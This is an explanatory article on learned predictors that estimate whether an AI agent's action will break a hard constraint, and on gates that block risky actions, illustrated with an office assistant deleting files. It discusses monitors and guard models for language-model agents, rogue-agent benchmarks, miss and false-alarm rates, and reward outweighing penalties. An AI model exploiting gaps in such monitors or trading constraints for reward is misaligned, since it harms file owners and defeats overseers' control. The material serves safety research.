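# Predicting violations of hard constraints and using the prediction to gate an AI agent's actions

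## The violation event, the predictor and the gate

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions. It may be a robot finding its way down a corridor, or an assistant built on a language model that reads mail, runs commands and edits files. Some actions are so bad that no success at the task would make up for them. A **hard constraint** is a limit on such actions that nobody may trade against reward, however large. Ordinary software can enforce the limit if programmers can write it as an exact test, but often they can't. For example, whether a turn ends in a collision depends on what is around the corner, and whether a deletion is permissible depends on what the file's owner wants.

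One way around the difficulty is to learn to predict which actions will break the limit. Developers collect actions that broke it and actions that did not, train a model to estimate the probability that a new action will break it, and block the action before it takes effect if the estimate is too high. Roboticists were using this method to avoid collisions by 2017, and in 2026 developers use it to check the commands of language-model agents before they run.

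One example illustrates the violation event, the predictor and the gate. An AI office assistant has to keep a shared drive from filling up. It may delete a file only with its owner's consent.

### State, action and observation

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The **state**, s, is everything about the world that affects what happens next. For an agent clearing disk space, it includes every file on the drive, who owns it, who still needs it, and who has agreed to what. An **action**, a, is something the agent does, such as deleting last year's budget. The **reward** is the score, such as one point for each gigabyte freed, whether or not the files' owners consented. The **policy** is the rule, now usually a neural network, that picks the next action. Training adjusts the policy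 so that it collects more reward.

The assistant never has the whole state, only an **observation**, o, consisting of file names, dates, an access list, and a message in which somebody wrote "clear out the old stuff". The owner's consent is in their head, or in an email that the assistant has not opened. The same delete command can therefore be harmless in one case and a violation in another. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) addresses a related problem, finding AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. It treats authorisation as a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour. Its evaluation pairs an agent with a "behavioural twin" that runs the same script with the same shell and the same pattern of connections, but connects to a different remote service. A detector that ignores the remote service has to flag both or neither. Similarly, a predictor that received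 only the delete command would have to make the same prediction for a harmless deletion and a violation.

A planner that knew the position of every obstacle could compute whether a path hits one. A robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't know those positions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) therefore estimated the probability of a collision from the current state, the controls the robot was about to apply and the current sensor reading, from which a model might infer where the obstacles are. For their quadrotor, they left out the state and gave the network only the commands and a grey image of 16 by 16 pixels. Below, s stands for whatever part of the state the system knows for certain (such as its own speed or the free space on the disk), and o stands for its evidence about the rest.

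### The event and its probability

Let V = 1 if an action breaks the hard constraint, at once or through what follows, and V = 0 if it does not. This event is the **violation**. The **violation predictor** is a learned model that estimates

P(V = 1 | s, a, o),

the probability of a violation given the state, the proposed action and the observation. Put in terms of frequencies: of all the occasions that look like this one and on which the agent does this, on what share does a violation follow? Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, set their problem up in the same form, and ask of a definition of harm only that it yield a binary event.

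The phrase "through what follows" needs a time limit before anyone can assign labels. Kahn and colleagues counted a collision at any point during the short sequence of controls being considered, which for the real quadrotor was three steps of half a second each. An office assistant needs a longer window. If it moves a file to a bin that empties automatically after thirty days, the file is destroyed, and the constraint violated, only when the bin empties.

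The labels usually come from one of three sources. The simplest is a recorded accident. Kahn and colleagues fitted a model car with switches on its front that registered every impact, cut the recordings into short stretches, and labelled each stretch by whether it contained an impact. These labels are hard to dispute, but collecting them requires real accidents. In the quadrotor experiments, a human pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and the researchers counted each takeover as a collision. This is close to the second source, a person's veto. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), an overseer watches the agent and can stop it, and each decision to stop it or not becomes a label. This requires no accidents, but the labels record the overseer's judgement about what would have happened.

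The easiest way to get labels is to have a model apply a written rule. A developer gives a language model the rule "never delete a file whose owner has not agreed" and ten thousand logged deletions, and the model marks each one. Bengio and colleagues allow for such labels but note that the model may produce them "perhaps unreliably". Their reliability depends partly on how clear the rule is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can foresee that a series of innocent-looking steps will end in wrongdoing. Its labels came from GPT-5-mini, which had also written the cases, and were then compared with the judgements of human annotators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators agreed with the model's labels at 0.624 and with one another at 0.464. The paper reasonably treats this as support for the labels, but it also suggests how much educated people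 differ about what counts as wrongdoing, which limits the precision of the labels and of any predictor trained on them.

Training turns the zeros and ones into a probability by way of a penalty for bad guesses, the **cross-entropy**. For one example with label V and prediction p it is

−[V log p + (1 − V) log(1 − p)].

If the action was a violation and the predictor gave it 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11; if the predictor gave it 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. Suppose the predictor gives the same probability p to a thousand similar past deletions, twenty of which were violations. The average penalty is −[0.02 log p + 0.98 log(1 − p)], and setting its derivative to zero gives p = 0.02. The prediction that minimises cross-entropy is therefore the observed frequency, which is why the output can be read as a probability. The last layer of a network produces an unbounded number y, the logistic function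 1/(1 + e^(−y)) maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy. Kahn and colleagues trained their collision model this way.

The argument applies only to cases like those in the training data. In other cases, the predictor's output need not match any frequency. This difference between the cases in training and those in use is called **distribution shift**.

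### What a gate does with the score

The predictor produces a number, and the **gate** is the rule that turns that number into a decision. The simplest gate has a **threshold** and blocks any action whose predicted probability of violation exceeds it. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues tested, for example, removes every action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a set level, and the episode ends if no actions remain.

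Ending the episode is seldom acceptable outside an experiment, so a gate needs a **fallback** to replace the blocked action. It can substitute a safe action. When Saunders and colleagues had an agent play the video game Pong with the bottom of the screen off limits, they replaced every blocked move with "up". The office assistant could move the file to an archive. The gate can also ask the agent for another proposal or ask a person, here the file's owner, to decide. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, set an order of fallbacks for a robot that has no admissible action left. The robot brakes to a stop, then backs up to an earlier position, then generates a larger batch of candidate actions, and finally calls a human operator. They ask for a count of how often the robot uses each fallback, because a robot that stays safe only by constantly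 stopping isn't useful.

The remaining option is to let the action through and subtract a penalty from the reward, for instance λ times the predicted probability, where λ sets the severity. Blocking prevents a deletion regardless of its reward or what the policy has learned, whereas a penalised deletion still runs. The agent receives a lower score for it, and training then makes similar deletions less likely. The agent learns nothing from the penalty until it has tried such deletions, and even then a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Suppose λ is 100 and the assistant is considering deleting a 40-gigabyte folder with a predicted probability of 0.3. The penalty is 30 points and the reward is 40, so training will push the policy towards deleting the folder.

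Kahn and colleagues used a penalty inside a planner, which takes the penalty into account when choosing an action and so does not have to learn from it first. Here too, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty. Saunders and colleagues combined blocking with a penalty. They replaced the forbidden action and gave the agent a penalty instead of the reward, so that it could learn to stop proposing actions the gate would block.

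### Misses, false alarms and rare violations

A gate can make two kinds of error: a **miss**, or false negative, where it allows a violating action, and a **false alarm**, or false positive, where it blocks a harmless one. Misses matter more for a hard constraint, so Zhong and colleagues use the share of collisions that their predictor misses as their main safety measure, ahead of the robot's success rate. Their full system reduced that share from 21% to 14% in simulation.

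A false alarm may do less harm than a missed violation, but false alarms can be far more numerous when violations are rare. Suppose one deletion in a thousand lacks the owner's consent, and the gate catches 95% of these but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Over 100,000 deletions, it would catch 95 violations, miss 5, and block 999 harmless deletions.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
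| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless deletions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 blocks, or about 9%, are correct, because the 1% false alarm rate applies to 999 times as many harmless actions as there are violations. Expecting most blocks to be correct because the gate catches 95% of violations and wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless actions is the base-rate fallacy. Catching all 100 violations would leave the share of correct blocks at about 9%, but cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, similarly found that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits the performance of software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

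The same calculation applies to monitors of language-model agents, though violations are less rare in the benchmarks used to test them. In the test set of *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, 8.1% of cases are rogue. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of them and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the rest, so about 60% of its alerts were right. A guard that matched fixed patterns caught 86% but also flagged 78% of the harmless cases, so only about 9% of its alerts were right. *PreAct-Bench* sets the share of bad cases at 8% and requires a monitor to miss at most a quarter of them, with at least 70% of its flags correct. None of the models it reports on met both requirements. GPT-5.4 raised no false flags but missed 31% of the bad cases. Gemma3-27B, a smaller open model, missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its flags were wrong.

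The harm from a false alarm also depends on how much work it interrupts. If the gate delays only the flagged deletion, a false alarm rate of 1% delays 1% of harmless deletions. If each alarm halts the whole job, a job of a hundred harmless deletions with independent errors has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of being halted at least once. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers this chance a little. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of detectors that look for leaks in an agent's tool calls, set its threshold so that 5% of benign calls were flagged. At least one flag appeared in 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if errors were independent. A threshold that suits the review of single calls is therefore far too low for a gate that stops the agent.

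### Calibration

A predictor has good **calibration** when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that one in ten of the actions it scores 0.1 violates a constraint. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* gives an example of poor calibration in which only 60% of the patients given a heart-attack score of 70% go on to have a heart attack.

Calibration is separate from the ability to tell good cases from bad. Squaring every score that a predictor gives doesn't change the ranking of the actions, but it turns a 0.1 into a 0.01. Conversely, a predictor that returned 0.001 for every deletion in the example above would be perfectly calibrated but worthless, since no threshold could separate one deletion from another. Guard models, the language models that judge an agent's or a chatbot's output, can be good at one and worse at the other. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two of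 them, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, were among the strongest classifiers in its comparison but were less reliable in their stated confidence. Besides the average error, the paper counts the wrong verdicts that a model gives with more than 90% confidence, because no sensible threshold would catch them.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw score y by a constant fitted on separate data before applying the logistic function. *UniGuard* (2026), which uses it on guard models, notes that it can reduce overconfidence without changing which class the model predicts. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026),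 a single temperature reduced one guard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. Temperature scaling could not help another guard in that comparison, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, because almost no scores lay between the extremes for a threshold to separate. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) found that predictors working from camera images are also typically overconfident in the outcome they favour, and that recalibration reduced their calibration error even for predictions far ahead.

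Rarity makes its own trouble here. Since violations are scarce, developers often train on a set with as many violations as harmless actions, or give the violations extra weight. The network then learns the frequencies of that artificial world. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to convert the output, on the assumption that only the proportion of violations has changed and that violations and harmless actions each look as they did before. If b is the proportion in training, b′ the proportion in use and p the predictor's output, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

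p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)].

Suppose a predictor trained on equal numbers of violations and non-violations gives a deletion a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If one in a thousand deletions is a violation where the predictor is used, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, and the probability of a violation is just under 0.01.

### Where to put the threshold

With a calibrated probability in hand, the threshold follows from two costs. Let L be the loss from a violation and B the cost of blocking an action. If the gate allows an action with violation probability p, the expected loss is pL. If it blocks, the cost is B whatever the truth of the matter. Blocking is cheaper when pL > B, that is, when

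p > B/L.

If a lost spreadsheet takes its owner five hours to rebuild, and a block means asking the owner a question that takes one minute to answer, then B/L is 1/300 and the gate should block any deletion with more than a 0.33% chance of lacking consent. For a file with a nightly backup that takes two minutes to restore, the threshold is one half. The threshold can differ between actions. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) sets one for each bank transfer according to the sums at stake, so it can be rational to stop a large transfer that is most likely legitimate. The rule requires p to be a probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) makes calibration an explicit condition of any threshold derived from losses, because a score that only ranks cases cannot be compared with a ratio of losses.

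Another common formula for the threshold is easily confused with this one. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) divides the cost of a false alarm by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss, which is B/(B + L) in the notation used here. This formula assumes that a correct block has no cost. That assumption fails in Elkan's bank example, where refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whether the applicant would have repaid or defaulted. The owner likewise spends a minute whatever the answer is, so B/L is the right form here. When B is much smaller than L, the two formulas give nearly the same threshold (1/300 against 1/301).

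L and B also determine whether a gate is worth having. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculates the expected loss of a warning system from its hit rate, its false alarm rate and the rarity of the event. For the 100,000 deletions above, his method gives an expected loss of 100L without a gate and 1,094B + 5L with one. The gate therefore reduces the expected loss if L is more than about eleven and a half times B. L is easily that large for the spreadsheets, but on a drive where everything has a backup, the gate would increase the expected loss.

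A low threshold produces many false alarms, even when the predicted probabilities are accurate. In the example in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004), six villagers each lose an hour worth $10 when they respond to an alarm, and the three sheep they protect are worth $200 each. The boy should therefore shout whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%, although up to nine in ten shouts may then be false. After that many false alarms, the villagers stop coming. If people's willingness to respond rises in step with the threshold, and forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best threshold for a very cheap response rises from near zero to about 58%. A gate that blocks actions without asking avoids this problem, but one that asks the owner does not, because after enough pointless questions the owner approves the next one without reading it and misses the violation.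 According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, a detector that constantly interrupts its users loses their trust within a day.

All of this assumes that the loss L is finite. If L is infinite, as the word "hard" might suggest, B/L is zero and the gate blocks every action that carries any risk of a violation.

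## What a hard limit means when a violation is only probable

If the loss L is infinite, the threshold is zero. A learned predictor with a logistic output always gives a probability above zero, so the gate blocks every deletion the office assistant proposes. The fallbacks could also cause a violation, since moving the file to an archive might corrupt it and the owner might approve the wrong file by mistake. Any nonzero probability of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so the calculation cannot favour an option with a one-in-a-million chance of violation over one with a 90% chance.

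*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes this difficulty for any theory in which one reason outranks another no matter how much of the other is at stake, as a hard constraint outranks reward. If the higher reason forbids every action with any chance of a violation, it forbids nearly everything. Huemer's example is the duty to keep promises, since any action might break a promise one has forgotten. If the higher reason forbids only actions that are certain to be violations, it almost never applies. The remaining option is a risk threshold between 0 and 1, above which no benefit can justify the action and below which a large enough benefit can.

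Maximising a single score will not produce such a level. Barrington (2022) observes in *Deontological decision theory* that if some amount of good outweighs a small risk, a larger amount should outweigh a larger risk. With a finite L, if one gigabyte justifies a risk of 0.001, then 300 gigabytes justify a risk of 0.3. The cap therefore has to be a rule separate from the reward. Designers weigh safety against usefulness when they set the cap, and the agent cannot change it afterwards, however many gigabytes it would gain.

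### Four readings of "never"

Suppose a job consists of steps t = 0, 1, …, T, and let V_t = 1 if the action at step t is a violation. The strictest reading of "never" is the literal one:

P(V_t = 1 for some t) = 0.

This is the aim of robust control, the branch of engineering where a controller must stay within its limits under every disturbance its model allows, however improbable. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, show how to find policies that never enter an unsafe state. Their method starts with a dangerous set containing the unsafe states and works backwards from the end of the task. It adds a state to the set if every action there has some chance of leading into the set at the next step. The agent may then take only actions that cannot lead into the set. If the starting state is in the set, no policy can guarantee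 that the agent avoids unsafe states.

The calculation depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are, so a remote possibility rules out an action just as a near-certainty does. Owners can always change their minds a minute before a deletion, so the office assistant could never delete anything. An agent also can't meet the standard while it is still learning what is dangerous. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm starts by treating everything as safe and finds the unsafe states by entering them. They prove that its total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average violation per step falls towards zero, but the early violations still happen.

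A far more common reading caps an average. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities and earns a reward. The **constrained Markov decision process**, for which the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name, adds a cost c_t at each step. The agent must earn as much reward as it can subject to

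E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d,

where the discount factor γ, which is at most 1, shrinks the costs that come later. If each violation costs 1 and γ = 1, the formula caps the expected number of violations per job. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its popularity to the fact that cost and reward have the same form. A developer can combine them in one score, r − λc, and apply ordinary reinforcement learning, adjusting λ until the average cost meets the cap.

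Individual jobs can differ greatly from the average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a two-move agent. Going left earns one point and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If the damage must never exceed five units, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay within five, the optimal policy in the paper goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. About one episode in six then ends with no damage, and about one in six ends with ten units or more.

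Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, capped the probability of an accident instead. They pick out a set of error states, for instance those in which the temperature of a chemical plant is high enough to cause an explosion, and define the risk of a policy as the probability that it ever enters one. In the notation used here, the constraint is

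P(V_t = 1 for some t) ≤ ω.

They kept risk separate from reward partly for moral reasons. The reward in such a plant is its yield, and they thought it inappropriate to count an explosion in the same units when lives are at stake. They also had a practical reason: a large negative reward for error states steers the agent away from them, but the designer still doesn't know how much risk remains.

Their algorithm maximises ξ × value − risk. It starts with ξ = 0, which yields the safest policy it can find, and raises ξ until the risk passes ω. On a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column, the lowest risk it reached was 0.062, so it would have found no acceptable policy with ω set to 0.05. Geibel and Wysotzki expected the risk to fall if the agent could observe more, such as inflow rates.

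Checking a cap of this kind takes a lot of data. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extend a training method to such caps and test it on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their theorem gives a sufficient number of simulated episodes for each policy update. To estimate the probability of an accident to within 0.01, with a 5% chance of error, that number is more than 80,000, and it is a hundred times larger for ten times the precision. They acknowledge that their experiments do not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

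If the job ends at its first violation, the average number of violations equals the probability of a violation, because the number can only be 0 or 1. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses this to connect three of the readings. It starts from a constrained Markov decision process in which entering a forbidden state counts as 1. With no discounting (γ = 1), the constraint caps the probability of any violation, and if the cap is also zero, the problem becomes one of robust control.

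A gate with a threshold does something else. It caps each action separately:

P(V_t = 1 | s_t, a_t, o_t) ≤ ε for every t.

The advantage is that safe steps cannot offset a dangerous one. Xiong and colleagues point out that a cap on the total cost allows this, because many low-cost steps can leave room for a single step with a very high cost.

The table applies the caps to three ways of clearing the shared drive, all of which would fail the zero-risk rule.

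| Way of doing the job | Chance of any violation (cap 0.01) | Expected number of violations (cap 0.01) | Riskiest single action (cap 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent deletions, each with a risk of 0.0005 | 0.39: over | 0.5: over | 0.0005: within |
| One deletion with a risk of 0.005, and no other risk | 0.005: within | 0.005: within | 0.005: over |
| 200 deletions that all rely on one message, which the assistant has misread with probability 0.0005 | 0.0005: within | 0.1: over | 0.0005: within |

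The cap on the probability of any violation treats two hundred wrongful deletions as no worse than one, so it allows the gamble on the message. The cap on the expected number doesn't. No plan could pass the cap on the expected number and fail an equal cap on the probability, because whenever there is any violation the number is at least 1. Hence

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violations].

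A cap on the average cost is looser than a cap on the probability of violation only if the designer sets it higher or discounts later costs. Mestres and colleagues note that, with a suitable choice of cost, a cap on the average can imply a cap on the probability, although the two are not equivalent.

### How small risks add up

Now suppose that the gate's threshold is 0.001 and that the agent takes 1,000 independent actions, each exactly at the threshold. The gate allows them all. The chance of at least one violation is

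1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63.

If each action independently has a 0.001 chance of violating the limit, the chance of at least one violation passes one half at the 693rd action, and a violation is almost certain by the 10,000th. If the risks are not independent, the chance over 1,000 actions can be anywhere from 0.001, when either all the actions violate the limit or none do, to 1, when exactly one always does. The expected number of violations over those 1,000 actions is one in every case.

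Lowering the threshold helps, but keeping the chance of a violation over the whole job at 0.001 requires a threshold of about one in a million, and hardly any developer could check a predictor at that level. Even three million allowed actions without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the average rate was below one in a million.

### Acts that are permissible one at a time

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used the same arithmetic to argue against absolute moral prohibitions. Tarsney (2018) retells their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. The only way to save either group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. In the example, morality requires shooting a skier who means to kill and absolutely forbids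 shooting one who is oblivious, but nobody can tell which kind either skier is.

Suppose the prohibition applies once the chance of innocence exceeds 10%, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. Then one ought to shoot each skier, considered separately. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so one must not shoot both. Jackson and Smith add that a good enough marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet. That seems to be a single act with a 17% risk, so the threshold forbids it, even though the threshold allows killing the same two skiers with separate bullets.

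A gate that scores one action at a time can miss risk that adds up across actions. Suppose a folder holds a thousand files, and there is an independent 0.1% chance that each file's owner has not consented to its deletion. The gate blocks a single command that deletes the folder, because that command has a 63% chance of being a violation, but it allows a thousand commands that delete the files one by one, because each has only a 0.1% chance.

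Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* that the threshold survives if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces a 9% chance of wrongful death whether or not anyone shoots the other, so the second shot gives neither a new complaint. This fits many hard constraints, because consent belongs to particular people. It suggests that the office assistant should keep a separate tally of risk for each owner. On this view, if each file carries a risk of 0.001, a single owner of a thousand files can object, but a thousand owners with one file each cannot.

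However, Huemer's counterexample to limits on the risk to each person is hard to answer. A soldier can end a war, and save many more lives than he takes, in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. No inhabitant of the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk, so a limit of 10% per person forbids shooting the brother but permits destroying a city. Similarly, a script that was certain to wipe the files of one owner, chosen at random from a thousand, would pass a limit of 0.001 per owner. Tracking the risk to each person can therefore supplement a limit on total harm but can't replace it. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, thinks such puzzles call for an account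 of risk based on what would normally happen instead of on probability, but a predictor of P(V = 1) doesn't measure what would normally happen.

Tarsney prefers to judge each choice alone and to deny that a combination of choices has any moral status beyond that of its parts. If the marksman could shoot the skiers separately, he is making two choices, whether he uses one bullet or two, and both are permissible. Tarsney admits the awkward consequence that whether he may kill both depends on whether he could have killed them separately. If the only available shot would hit both skiers, he has just one choice, with a 17% risk, and the rule forbids it.

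Tarsney also tries to set the threshold, which B/L cannot do when L is infinite. He ranks breaking an absolute duty below every ordinary outcome and fulfilling one above them all, then applies **stochastic dominance**. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In the simplest case, the morally safe option dominates the tempting one when the tempting one has at least a 50% chance of being forbidden. Tarsney concedes that this is too lax for grave matters, such as a judge's duty not to punish the innocent, and treats it as the least caution that rationality requires. This threshold is unsuitable for a gate because it would allow a deletion with a 49% chance of lacking consent.

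### A budget for the whole job

The obvious repair is to cap the job instead of the action. The designer gives the agent a **risk budget** Δ, each action uses up its predicted probability of violation, p_t, and the gate blocks any action that would take the sum over the budget:

p_0 + p_1 + … + p_t ≤ Δ.

The chance of any violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, so an agent that stays within the budget has at most a Δ chance of a violation if the predictions are right. This holds even if the risks are not independent. Wachi and colleagues credit Ono and colleagues (2015) with using this inequality to replace a cap on the probability of any violation, which is hard to handle directly, with a cap on a sum. With Δ = 0.01, the assistant can make a hundred deletions with a risk of 0.0001 each or one with a risk of 0.01, and it does best to delete the files that free the most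 space per unit of risk.

The sum can greatly overstate the danger. For the 200 deletions that all rely on one message, the chance of any violation is 0.0005, but the sum reaches 0.01 after twenty deletions and the gate stops the job. The sum also still includes risks that have passed. Even when the first hundred owners have confirmed that they did consent, and those deletions can no longer turn out to be violations, the budget they used is not restored. If it were restored after every action that turned out to be safe, the agent could keep acting until it committed a violation, and over 1,000 actions at 0.001 each, the chance of at least one violation would again be 63%.

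The philosophers Huemer and Tarsney object to making an act's permissibility depend on the risks someone has already taken. Huemer imagines a court system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the permitted risk. Over millions of trials, the total risk of convicting an innocent person will still almost certainly exceed the permitted level, so a limit on the whole series forbids the system. If each juror has a personal risk budget instead, one jury might convict on a 95% probability of guilt, while another needs 99% because it has already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence. Tarsney considers a person who can repeatedly save ten lives at a 1% risk of killing an innocent bystander. After a thousand such rescues, the chance of having killed at least one bystander is about 99.996%. Tarsney finds it implausible that this person must refuse the next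 rescue when a stranger may perform it, merely because the stranger has used less of a lifetime's "moral risk budget".

These objections are strong when refusing to act lets people die, since the ten people in the last avalanche have as good a claim to rescue as the first ten. They are weaker against a gate on an office assistant, where running out of budget means somebody has to answer a question. Deciding what the budget covers is a problem in both cases. If every job gets its own budget of 0.01, a company that runs 10,000 jobs should expect up to a hundred violations, and an agent that splits one job into ten gets ten budgets. If all the company's agents share one budget, a careless agent can use it up and leave none for the careful ones.

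*Law-Following AI*, a series of online posts, links to a forum question that applies the simpler cap on each action to law-breaking by a general AI system. The question proposes permitting only actions with a probability of breaking any law below 0.0001, or only those with an expected number of broken laws below 0.001. The stated reason is the puzzle of the infinite loss. If avoiding crime takes absolute priority over everything people want the system to do, the surest policy is to do nothing, and a looser limit might avoid that. The system would have to predict whether it will break the law, not whether it will be caught, and the limits could vary with the severity of the penalty.

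One reply was that nobody can write down what breaks the law in a form a program could use. A lawyer in the discussion added that many laws turn on standards such as reasonableness, which a jury may apply only after the event, but that a capable system could estimate how the jury would decide. A system that made that estimate would be predicting violations. The proposed cap applies to each action separately. An agent that takes a thousand independent actions a day, each with a risk just under 0.0001, has about an even chance of breaking a law within a week.

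## Predicted danger as a penalty, 2016 to 2017

Two early neural systems for predicting violations turned the predicted danger into a penalty and relied on the penalty being large enough to keep the agent away from danger. Neither capped the predicted danger per action or per job.

### Agents that forget their accidents

*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016, last revised 2018) starts from a defect in the deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN is a neural network that estimates, for each action open to the agent, the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards a target computed from what happened after the action.

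Early in training, the agent has many accidents, so its training data contain many examples of them. Once it learns to avoid accidents, it stops adding new examples, and the old ones become a tiny share of the data. Because the same weights produce the estimates for every state, an adjustment made for ordinary states can also change the estimates near the accident, and the data contain almost no examples to correct the change. The agent drifts back to its old behavior, has the accident again, and has to relearn how to avoid it. Lipton and colleagues named this the Sisyphean curse. An agent with a separate table entry for every state would not forget in this way, but no table is large enough for camera images.

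Adventure Seeker is a very simple game built to show the problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 each turn, plus some random noise. The reward each turn equals the position, so it is larger higher up the hill, but a player who goes past the right-hand edge falls off and the episode ends. The solution is to move left above some height and right below it. The DQN quickly found a policy close to this, then alternated between it and a policy of always moving right. Its rate of falls settled at a constant level despite further training. Replaying past failures more often didn't help, and neither did a variant of the algorithm that learns the value of the policy it is currently following.

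### The fear model

**Intrinsic fear** adds a second network, the fear model F, which estimates from a state the probability that a catastrophe will follow within k steps, where k is called the **fear radius**. The method assumes that the agent can recognise a catastrophe once it has happened. The k states leading up to a catastrophe go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. After every move, the fear model trains on a small batch, half of it from each buffer. Danger states therefore remain half of its training data however rare catastrophes become, which protects it from the forgetting that affects the DQN.

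The protection leaves the fear model uncalibrated. If a competent agent spends one step in a thousand within the fear radius, Elkan's correction for training on an artificial mix converts a fear score of 0.1 to a probability of about 0.0001, 0.5 to about 0.001, and 0.9 to about 0.009. Rescaling the penalty can't fix this, because the highest of these scores is nine times the lowest, while the true probabilities differ by a factor of about 80. The correction also changes as the agent improves and danger becomes rarer. F can still rank states by danger, which is enough to steer an agent away from the worst of them but not to apply a risk threshold.

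The fear model affects behaviour only through the DQN's training target. Leaving out discounting, the ordinary target after a move from state s to state s′ with reward r is r + max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the estimated value of the best next action a′. With intrinsic fear it becomes

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where the fear factor λ sets the severity. If the move ends the episode in a catastrophe, there is no next action and the target is r − λ. Since each state's target depends on the estimate for the next state, the penalty spreads backwards to states from which the agent tends to wander into danger. Lipton and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero, because training was more stable that way.

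### What the theorem bounds

Penalising an agent for going near danger might make it worse at its task. Lipton and colleagues put a limit on the loss. Let η(π) be the average reward per step under policy π, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let π* be the best policy without the penalty and π̃ the best policy with it. If F is zero outside the danger zone, and π* spends at most a fraction ε of its steps inside it, then

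η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε.

In the proof, the penalty lowers the score of π* by at most λε per step, because F is never more than 1. The policy π̃ is the best one with the penalty included, so it then scores at least as high as π*. Removing the penalty can only raise the score of π̃, so its score without the penalty is at most λε per step below that of π*.

With λ = 40, the value in Adventure Seeker, and a best policy that spends one step in a thousand in the danger zone, the agent gives up at most 0.04 of reward per step. If the best policy spends one step in forty there, the bound reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, and guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore useful only when the best policy rarely enters the danger zone, which isn't the case in some jobs. Lipton and colleagues mention a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave at a steeper angle. The closest shaves are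 nearly cuts, so the best policy is often in the danger zone and ε is large.

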